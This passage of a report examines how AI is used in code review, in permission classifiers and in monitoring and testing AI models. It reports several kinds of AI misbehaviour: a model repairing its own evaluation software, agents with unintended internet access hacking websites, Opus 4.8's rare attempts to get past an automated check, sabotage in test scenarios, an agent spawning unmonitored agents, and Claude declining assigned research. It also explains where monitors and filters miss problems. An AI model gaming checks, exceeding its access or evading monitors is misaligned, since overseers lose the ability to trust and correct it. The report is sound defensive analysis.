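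paddo's own records suggest that the problem is real. Over five weeks, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such reviews, they found at least one serious bug that held up when Claude checked it. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another user's files.

The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some of the code was written after Claude's review, and Claude had worked at a medium effort setting. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but paddo did not test this. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a programming task, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon always passed them. On another task, models from every company failed, so adding a second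 company's model won't catch everything either.

Human reviewers probably differ from Claude more than Gemini does, which is a reason to keep them, but the difference only helps if they read the code carefully.

### From permission prompts to a classifier

Code review happens after an agent has written code, but the commands it runs while working can delete files or publish secrets before anyone reviews the code. Claude Code therefore used to ask for the user's permission before running a command or editing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned that people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

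As with the hospital alerts, a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they were evidently willing to say no when they had something worth reading.

Anthropic then tested the permission prompts on 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

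This is more direct evidence of barrier erosion than the hospitals' override rates, because every planted command was one that people should have refused.

The replacement, called auto mode, is a classifier that checks risky types of action before they happen. Its input includes the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%.

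Keeping the prompts alongside the classifier would have made almost no difference, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August.

The experiment's testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones are harder for a classifier. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the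 project's history.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic called the March version of auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised people to check major changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode appears much better than a typical user who clicks through prompts, but nobody has shown that it is better than an attentive engineer who sees only a few important requests a day.

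Many users had already abandoned the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, and almost any classifier is an improvement for those users. Auto mode is also the default inside Anthropic, where it stopped Claude from shutting down processes and deleting machines, which would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of graphics processors.

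### How experienced users supervise agents

People who stop approving every action may still supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this using Claude Code data. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

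Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both numbers roughly doubled, but interruptions started from a low level.

How often users interrupt Claude doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command, because many interruptions are about getting the work done. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to carry on alone. Interruptions also come too late to stop an action that takes effect at once.

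Another weakness of the study is that Claude itself classified why people interrupted, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or better at supervising, from the start.

### Review at other companies

Many other companies have started to automate code review, though few have gone as far as Anthropic. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by the publication LeadDev, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

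In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The quality of that review is doubtful, however, because only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

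Most of these organisations would struggle to notice if their reviews got worse. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked the defects that reached users, while 30% said it tracked how much AI its developers used. The sponsor benefits if companies worry about human review but has less reason to want them to distrust AI review, so the 47% figure is probably not exaggerated to frighten them.

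Anthropic now sells much of its own process. In June 2026, its AI reviewer could comment on a customer's pull request but could not approve or block it, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*. In November, the company launched Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as an answer to the growing queue of unreviewed code. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), one Claude Ship agent reviews a change, another responds to failed tests and reviewers' comments, and a third, still in beta, handles approvals under a policy that the customer sets.

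The new product gives the rules themselves some protection. The command that starts the process will not automatically submit changes to the files that contain review instructions or control the tests, so a person has to do that by hand. Anthropic's training material, *AI in the PR review loop*, is also more cautious than its own team's practice and tells customers to require approval from the person responsible for the code. A customer who copies the Claude Code team's lowest tier without its staged releases, incident tests and months of comparison would have a much weaker set of barriers.

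### Who still understands the code

The changes may have affected code review's other purpose more. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) reports that engineers on the Claude Code team, which Fung leads, used to look for the person who had written a piece of code but now ask Claude first. New engineers contribute real code within their first week, and team members have explicit permission to abolish old processes that no longer seem useful.

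Asking Claude about code is often faster than asking a colleague, and it works even when the original author has left. Claude may also give a new engineer a better explanation than a busy colleague would. InfoQ reports that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, though that was probably true of most large programs before AI.

The loss matters when a change is risky enough to need a human reviewer. Thariq Shihipar, a team member, told Willison that people who write complex changes sometimes produce a separate explanation to help reviewers. If Claude writes the code and the explanation, and then answers the reviewer's questions, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. A second person would still review the change, but that person would no longer be an independent source of knowledge about the code.

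The engineers who now own the critical parts of Claude Code presumably learned much of what they know by writing and reviewing code themselves. Fung says that every change is now Claude-assisted by default, and recalls no exception in the previous four months. The next owners will therefore have to learn another way. Bainbridge had the same worry about what would happen to automated plants once their former manual operators retired.

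Fung recommends that engineering leaders track how quickly new staff become productive, how long changes take and how many changes involve Claude. All three measures could improve while engineers' understanding of the code declined. The team already scores its AI reviewer on past incidents. It could also test its human reviewers by planting faults in a few changes to critical code and checking whether the code's owners find them without Claude's help.

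## Testing and monitoring AI models with the help of AI models

Code review checks the software an AI model writes. AI companies also have to check the model itself, and they increasingly use AI for that too. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped repair the software that was testing it. Nobody has found that this did any harm, but a fault in a test is hard to spot because people judge the model by its results on that test.

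### The layers between training and use

A new model usually passes through four oversight layers:

- *Capability tests* measure whether the model could do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon or take over the work of AI researchers.
- *Alignment tests* look for *misaligned* behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended, such as deceiving users.
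- *Monitoring* checks what the model does when the company's own staff use it, which they often start doing before its release.
- People decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

Anthropic now uses AI in all four. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 4.8, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the risk report that the company published in August. A system card is a document of test results released with a new model.

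| Layer | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Helps to repair the test software and analyse results | Specialist teams write a report, and another team criticises it |
| Alignment tests | Stages about 2,600 test sessions and scores the new model's behaviour | Researchers write most of the scenarios and read some of the transcripts |
| Monitoring | Reads records of internal use and picks out suspicious cases | Researchers review about 50 cases a week |
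| Release decision | Checks a draft of the alignment findings for omissions | Senior staff make the final judgement |

Humans still make the final decision. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decided which level of safeguards the model needed. But AI had helped to produce, select or summarise much of the evidence they had.

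### A model that debugged its own tests

A capability test relies on programs that set the tasks, run the model, record what it does and score the result, and a fault in any of these programs can make the score wrong. Anthropic wrote that its staff, under time pressure, had "used the model extensively via Claude Code to debug its own evaluation infrastructure" and had also used it to analyse the results.

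Anthropic wrote that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

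*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. If a misaligned model had tampered with its tests, one would expect to see no evidence of misalignment. The circularity is only partial, though, because Anthropic's confidence in its training methods came from experience with earlier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research had also tested Opus 4.6 from outside the company. Anthropic did not say which tests the model had repaired, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence depended on those repairs.

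Anthropic's reasons also address only a model with bad goals, but an honest mistake could do similar damage. In a hypothetical example, a company treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60 of 100 tasks. The model solves 65, but a faulty repair makes the scoring program record eight of those as failures. The model scores 57, so the company does not treat it as dangerous.

A tired engineer could have made the same mistake, and Opus 4.6 may well have removed more faults than it introduced. But if an engineer accepts the model's repair without understanding it, no person has thought it through. The same is true of commands that coding agents run without asking for permission.

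A scoring error of this kind probably would not have changed Anthropic's decision about whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model's scores had already roughly reached the level where Anthropic could no longer rule this out from the tests alone, so the company relied on its researchers' impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, even with the supporting software they expected in the near future.

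### What the later risk reports added

A few days after the release, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether Opus 4.6 might, among other things, alter the results of safety research. The company rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to some unpublished evidence and drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. Outside measurements like these are a good way to address the problem of a model repairing its own tests, because a fault in Anthropic's software would not affect them.

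The report's most useful evidence about the alignment tests comes from exercises in which Anthropic deliberately made models misbehave and then tried to catch them. This is a form of seeded-fault testing where the planted fault is a whole model.

| Models under test | Who looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with instructions to behave oddly | AI auditor alone | Identified 7 of 10 |
| Four with training that made them subtly misaligned | AI auditor, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than comparable normal models |
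| Three with training to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person with an AI auditor | Identified all three, with no false alarms on two normal models |

These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. Seven successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. One of the three misses was a model that quietly did poor research, which is easy to mistake for lack of ability and is one of the behaviours Anthropic most needs to detect. All the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one exercise, a separate one with human investigators, used a model whose bad trait researchers had worked hard to hide.

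Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model offered only to selected customers. Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It called the risk from the model very low, but higher than for earlier models.

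The April document also defined the danger more narrowly. In February, Anthropic had included the possibility that a model might distort safety research through an innocent mistake in an important place. In April, it explicitly excluded "honest mistakes". The analysis therefore leaves out an ordinary bug that a model introduces while repairing a test, even though such a bug could weaken the test as much as sabotage. A company may still have good reason to study misalignment separately, since the remedies differ.

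In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

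The testing layer failed here as well as the models. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, and nobody noticed that they didn't. This failure also supports the higher rating, because a company that missed 141,006 instances of one problem should be less confident that it would notice others.

### Evaluators from the same family

Most of the AI models that check Claude are themselves Claude models. To test Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 as investigators. They invented situations, played users and sometimes gave the new model a real but isolated computer to work on. A separate model scored Opus 4.8's behaviour. A tool based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand records from the new model's training, and researchers reviewed the summaries and some of the records.

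In the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had already complained that most of the model's system card was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days to test it. The post also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

Anthropic reports that its two investigator models generally agreed, and that using either one alone would not have reversed any significant comparison between models. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one investigator, but the agreement is weaker evidence against a shared blind spot.

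Shared blind spots can cancel much of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, 4% of problems get past both, but if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, 11% do. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how much Claude models' blind spots overlap in alignment tests.

Testing with a model from another company should help, but that model would need access to confidential records, and its developer is likely to be a competitor. When Anthropic uses its own models, it can make the test situations more realistic by giving them internal documents, real code and examples of past misbehaviour. It is probably better to use both, and to give outside testers enough time to do more than confirm the company's results.

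For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a nearly finished draft of the alignment findings and asked it whether the draft left out any important concerns. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the tests. It called the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no test specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training (behaving well only to earn a good score). Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

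The review was useful because it exposed a gap, which the company then published. But the reviewer compared the draft with what staff already believed, much as the hospital's barcode scanner compared the tablets with the order. So it could catch a misleading summary but was much less likely to catch the staff's own mistakes.

Anthropic also found that Claude tended to look up its review of the previous system card and write a very similar one. Human reviewers copy last year's report too, but in this case Anthropic told Claude to avoid the old review.

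### How much of the monitoring reaches a person

Anthropic's main internal monitoring reviews records of its models' actions after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of how this worked in mid-2026. A monitor based on Opus 4.6 read the reasoning and output that models produced for most internal users, including all such traffic from the most common agent software. A second monitor, based on Opus 4.8, also read the users' requests, but covered only a quarter of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. Some other traffic had only a 0.2% chance of being checked.

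Sampling detects repeated misbehavior much more reliably than a single incident. If a model misbehaves once, a 25% sample has a 25% chance of including the incident, and if it misbehaves ten times, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one. With a 0.2% sample, the chance of including at least one of the ten is only 2%. If sampling finds no misbehavior, that is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave routinely, but much weaker evidence that it has never done so.

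A second stage filters out false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. In tests, this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded more than half of the real problems. Anthropic needs some filter like this because, if nearly all of the 50 weekly cases are false alarms, researchers would otherwise face more than 9,000 a week and would probably start to dismiss them, as the pharmacists in San Francisco did.

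The drawback is that a problem has to get through every stage before a person sees it. Suppose the monitor reads 90% of the relevant activity and recognises 80% of the problems in it, and the filter keeps 45% of those. If researchers then recognise 95% of the real problems they read, they identify about 31% of all problems (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.95). Each stage added to a single monitoring process gives it another place to fail, unlike a barrier added to a bowtie's path, which makes an accident less likely. In this example, improving the filter would help more than extending the monitor to the last 10% of activity.

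Gaps in monitoring can also affect a company's most sensitive systems. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task among very sensitive computing resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or permission checks because of old instructions. Staff found out only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic said its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of those resources, but that it was working on this.

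### OpenAI's monitoring and outside testing

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor based on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session ends, the monitor examines the agents' actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. In March 2026, OpenAI said the monitor covered its standard internal deployments.

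A company's report on the cases its monitor flagged cannot show what the monitor missed, so it helps to have outsiders look for gaps. Mowshowitz reports that a METR staff member searched Anthropic's monitoring system for weaknesses and found several new ones. Anthropic said that none were as severe as those it already knew about, which is only partly reassuring because it means the company knew of worse ones.

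### Three ways oversight could weaken

Staff may pay less attention to a check that AI usually handles well. The evidence for this in AI companies is mostly indirect. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people approved dangerous actions by reflex, but they were paid testers, not safety researchers. Anthropic's warning about code that teams don't fully understand describes what may happen, without measuring it.

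In some incidents, problems went unnoticed for a long time. According to Mowshowitz, researchers running an experiment once wanted Claude to invent new ways of making models misaligned. Claude declined, and staff found out three days later when they read its notebook. In another case, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Neither case shows that AI had made staff less attentive, since nobody knows how quickly they would have noticed such problems before.

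Managers may also relax a check because the results look good. The clearest example is in code review, where the Claude Code team stopped requiring human approval for some files after its AI reviewer did well. The evidence from model testing is mixed. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for one summary measure of Opus 4.8's capabilities, down from 25 for earlier launches. The smaller set may be reasonable for a model less capable than one the company had already assessed.

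Other checks have become stricter despite commercial pressure to relax them. Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid having to make a difficult judgement about whether a model had crossed a threshold. By August, it was also reviewing models before its own staff could use them widely. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review is short, consists mostly of discussions among key people and relies on tests of earlier versions. His *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how managers at OpenAI took a popular internal system out of service for further testing, even though this slowed the company's own work.

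A misaligned model could also weaken a check on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, observed frontier models sabotaging code in test scenarios, and Anthropic has recorded very rare attempts by Opus 4.8 to get past an automated check on its work. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.8 was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, and its monitoring detected no long-running effort to escape oversight. Anthropic's findings are reassuring about frequent or clumsy sabotage, but less so about a model that can hide its aims, because such a model might have weakened the tests and monitors needed to reveal them.

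Many of the failures that Anthropic has disclosed were mistakes and need none of these explanations. One affected the written reasoning that models produce before they act, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for how this text looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to exclude the reasoning from scoring, but technical errors repeatedly caused some of it to be scored.

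In May, Anthropic estimated that this had affected about 0.1% of training episodes for Opus 4.8. By August, according to Mowshowitz, its estimates were 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. The monitor had not changed, but what it read may have become less informative. In a bowtie diagram, this would be a degradation factor on the monitoring barrier, one that could arise without anyone becoming careless or malicious.

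### Coverage and competence

The best argument for AI overseers is that they can read far more than people can. If a person needs five minutes for each record, reading 300,000 training records would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 drew on over a hundred hours of expert time. At that rate, a person could read 1,200 records in a hundred hours. Without AI, people could realistically review only a small sample, which would miss most rare problems.

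People who read only what AI selects may lose the ability to tell whether it selects well. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. When a monitor reports nothing unusual, an AI researcher needs to know what unusual behaviour looks like in raw records to judge whether the report is plausible. That knowledge comes from reading many records.

No published study has measured whether safety researchers are losing the skill of reading records unaided. The colonoscopy studies suggest experienced people may keep their skills for years, but they provide little evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start. Researchers who no longer have to read routine records also have more time for harder questions, so their overall competence could improve even if they become slower at reading records unaided.

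The issue will become more pressing as AI does more of the safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude independently trained other models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception. Researchers have also built automated tools to measure those problems. If one AI proposes a remedy and another reports that it works, someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is extremely difficult.

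Some important judgements already depend on people's own experience. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 could not replace its researchers, the most significant factor was that staff who worked with the model every day did not think it was close to doing so. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't come from an automated test. But its reliability depends on how well staff know what research involves, and they could lose some of that knowledge if they hand over most of the work to AI models.

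With modest effort, companies could preserve researchers' ability to find problems without AI. Each month, researchers could read a random sample of records without AI summaries and write down their concerns before checking what the monitor flagged. This would give them practice and show what the monitor misses. A few hundred records would not reveal the rarest problems, but they would show whether researchers and the monitor still identify the same common ones.

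## Finding weakened barriers in a bowtie analysis

A company that plans to automate part of its work can look for weakened safeguards in advance. A bowtie diagram shows the existing barriers in order, so an analyst can ask what the new component will do to each one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the bowtie from before the change and correct it until it matches how people really work.
2. Ask of every barrier whether the new component will remove it, distract the people who staff it, deskill them, overload them, feed them information or bypass them.
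3. Draw each "yes" as a degradation factor, with its own control.
4. List what each barrier relies on, and mark anything that two barriers share.
5. Measure how well each barrier works before the change, and again afterwards.

The correction in step 1 matters because official procedures leave things out. McLeod and Randle (2017) summarise advice from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", how a task looks from the office, from "work-as-done", which includes the compromises people make under pressure. It also includes unofficial safeguards, such as the pharmacy technician in San Francisco who would probably have questioned an absurd dose. One way to find these safeguards is to ask staff when they last stopped something from going wrong. In the interviews for *The Perils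 of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents drew bowties of risks in their own products and described what had made each control difficult to apply. The questions in step 2 would follow naturally from that exercise.

Accident reports give analysts reason to ask how people will respond to a new device. Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, examined 50 accidents in oil drilling. They identified 116 barriers that were in place or should have been, and could infer what had undermined 112 of them. In one case, a designer had fitted an automatic cut-off to end a filling job if the person in charge forgot to. The operator noticed the cut-off and walked away, leaving it as the only safeguard.

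The operator and the designer agreed about what the cut-off did but disagreed about its purpose, because designers see a backup as extra protection and operators see it as a chance to save effort. An analyst should therefore ask what people will stop doing once the new component is there. The study covers only accidents, so it cannot show how often a backup makes people less careful.

### A bowtie for AI-written code

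Suppose a coding agent writes a fifth of the software changes for a company's online service. The top event is a harmful AI-written change going live for all customers. Four barriers could prevent it: automated tests, an AI reviewer, a human reviewer and staged release, in which a few customers get the change first and engineers halt it if they see trouble. Staged release is a prevention barrier because the top event occurs only when the change reaches all customers.

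The company now plans to let a new version of the agent write nearly all changes, along with the tests for them.

| Barrier | How the new agent could weaken it | Possible control | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Feeds: one misunderstanding can affect both the code and its tests. Bypasses: the agent can edit a test that fails | A person writes the tests for critical functions, and the agent cannot edit them | Share of planted faults that the tests catch |
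| AI review | Feeds: the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent | Another company's model reviews a sample | Planted faults that each model misses, and that both miss |
| Human review | Overloads: five times as many AI-written changes arrive. Distracts: the reviewer sees that the AI found nothing. Deskills: reviewers rarely write code | A limit on changes per reviewer, AI findings hidden until the reviewer has recorded a view, and regular practice without AI | Planted faults caught with AI and without it |
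| Staged release | Overloads: engineers cannot tell which of many changes caused a problem. Bypasses: the agent's permissions let it widen a release | Smaller batches, and a separate role for widening a release | Time from a planted problem to a halt |

The company has no plan to remove a barrier, so the answer to that question is no in all four cases. A year later, though, a manager impressed by the AI reviewer's record may propose dropping human review for some files, which is a reason to repeat the exercise before every major change. Each entry in the table is only a possibility. The agent might instead write better tests than the engineers did, and the measurements in the last column would show it.

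The controls that protect a barrier can also erode. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, address this with a second, more detailed bowtie in which one barrier's failure becomes the top event. In their example, an operator must respond when the level alarm on a fuel tank sounds. A clear display protects this barrier, but too many alarms can defeat the display, so the next layer includes a review that removes unnecessary alarms.

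At the software company, a deadline could defeat the limit on changes per reviewer. Allowing only the head of engineering to lift the limit would protect it. Manton and colleagues expect two layers to be enough in most cases. The company could reasonably draw the second layer only for human review, because that barrier has the most ways to fail.

Some AI bowties would also benefit from the basic tests of what counts as a barrier. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example bowtie whose central event is the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. Both can reveal a problem, but neither stops it unless someone decides to act, so each is at most part of a barrier.

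### The cost of shared causes

Step 4 shows where barriers drawn as separate boxes on a bowtie depend on the same thing. In the table above, the same AI model writes the code, writes the tests and reviews the result, so three boxes rely on one source of judgement.

Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, found the same problem in a bowtie for the gate that releases excess water from a dam. The diagram showed intrusion detection, checks on sensor data and operator alarms as separate protections. If all three run on one network, an attacker who gets into it can weaken them together. They point out that the usual bowtie procedure doesn't require an analyst to look for such shared weaknesses.

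Reliability engineers often estimate the cost with the *beta-factor model*. It splits each checker's failures into those that come from a shared cause, which affect both checkers at once, and those that occur independently. Write p for the chance that each checker misses a fault and β (beta) for the share of misses with a shared cause. The chance that both miss it is

βp + ((1 − β) × p)²

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, they jointly miss 1%. If 30% of their misses share a cause, they jointly miss 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5%.

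| Share of misses with a common cause | Two reviewers jointly miss | Three reviewers jointly miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

A third reviewer would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of ten if the reviewers were independent, but hardly helps when 30% of misses are shared, because 3% of faults then get past all the reviewers, however many there are. Halving the shared misses does more good than adding a reviewer. This is a reason for the software company to choose a second reviewer who works from the original request over another copy of the same model.

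The 30% is an illustration, and real values can be higher. The Dutch mammography data imply a β of about 63% if the two readers were equally good. A company could estimate its own β by giving two reviewers the same planted faults, but it would need several hundred faults. With 100 faults and reviewers who each miss 10%, it would expect one joint miss if the reviewers were independent and three or four if β were 30%. That difference could easily arise by chance.

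The model also assumes that faults arise by accident. An attacker or a misaligned AI could look for the reviewers' shared blind spot and insert faults there, and the joint miss rate for such faults could be far higher than 3.5%.

### Formal models of people and AI checking together

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the version of this calculation that assumes independent failures to defend imperfect AI. The paper responds to a benchmark that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified less than 70% of hazards. It argues that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would together miss only 20% × 30% = 6%, making the pair 94% reliable.

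Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to the AI and their errors become correlated with its errors, but the 94% figure doesn't account for this. Suppose that 30% of the person's misses, or 6% of all hazards, have a cause that also makes the AI miss. The person then misses another 14% independently and the AI another 24%, so the pair misses 0.06 + 0.14 × 0.24, or about 9.4%, and reliability falls to 90.6%.

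The person may also become less careful. If they find only 65% of hazards once the AI is there, and 30% of the AI's misses are now shared, the pair misses about 14.5%. That is more than twice what Radpour's calculation gives, but still less than the 20% the person missed alone. This supports Radpour's main point that an AI that misses many hazards can still make a laboratory safer, as long as people act on its warnings. The danger is in using the 94% to justify removing another safeguard, such as a second person.

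Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, model what happens after an AI system makes an error:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, and E[S | H] is the average severity of any harm. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, so it depends on all the barriers between a faulty output and its consequences. A company can reduce this term without improving the AI, for example by requiring a person to confirm certain actions.

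The model holds the system's failure rate fixed at every level of automation, so it cannot represent a case like the ferry's autopilot, which weakened the barriers but also made dangerous drifts rarer. Its main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, also relies largely on assumed numbers. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and infer that each release had a 98% chance of failing. This estimate treats one disastrous release as typical, but a firm whose releases almost always failed would have gone out of business before then.

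### Measuring a barrier before and after

Approval rates are the easiest measure to collect but among the hardest to interpret. Suppose a reviewer rejects only faulty changes. If 4% of changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the approval rate is 96.8%. If 10% are faulty and the reviewer catches only 32% of them, the approval rate is the same. A rising approval rate is a reason to investigate, because it could result from either better code or worse review.

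Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that did not happen. Someone who approves a thousand changed lines in 20 seconds has not read them. A longer time is weak evidence of a thorough review, because the less thorough group in the circuit-board experiment spent about as long on each image as the other group.

Planting faults lets a tester measure the miss rate directly, because the tester knows how many there were. If a reviewer missed 5% of planted faults, the chance of catching all 60 in a test would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score on 60 faults therefore supports a miss rate below about 5%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a perfect score is three divided by the number of faults, so supporting a miss rate below 1% takes a perfect score on about 300. One miss in 60 raises the limit to almost 8%.

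Detecting a decline takes even more planted faults. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, a company would need about 200 planted faults before the change and 200 after it. A single reviewer given that many would notice the test, but a large team could share them over several months.

The result applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults, and may become more alert if they see far more faults than usual. The planted faults should therefore resemble real ones, arrive unannounced among ordinary work and change from one test to the next. The company must also remove every planted fault before release.

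Planting faults in normal work shows how well people check while the AI is helping them, and a drill that repeats the test with the AI switched off shows whether they can still do the job alone. A reviewer who does well in the drill but badly in normal work has kept the skill but relies too much on the AI. One who does badly in both may need practice. McLeod and Randle recommend that people responsible for a barrier practise under realistic conditions. Staff who know about a drill in advance will probably perform at their best.

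Before running any of these tests, the company has to decide what result would be good enough. McLeod and Randle say that bowties rarely state how well people must perform for a barrier to work, although equipment usually has such a standard. In their example, a crane driver should understand the overload alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. A standard for code review might require reviewers to find 90% of planted access-control faults without AI help. If the company sets the standard before the change, nobody can quietly lower it to fit the results.

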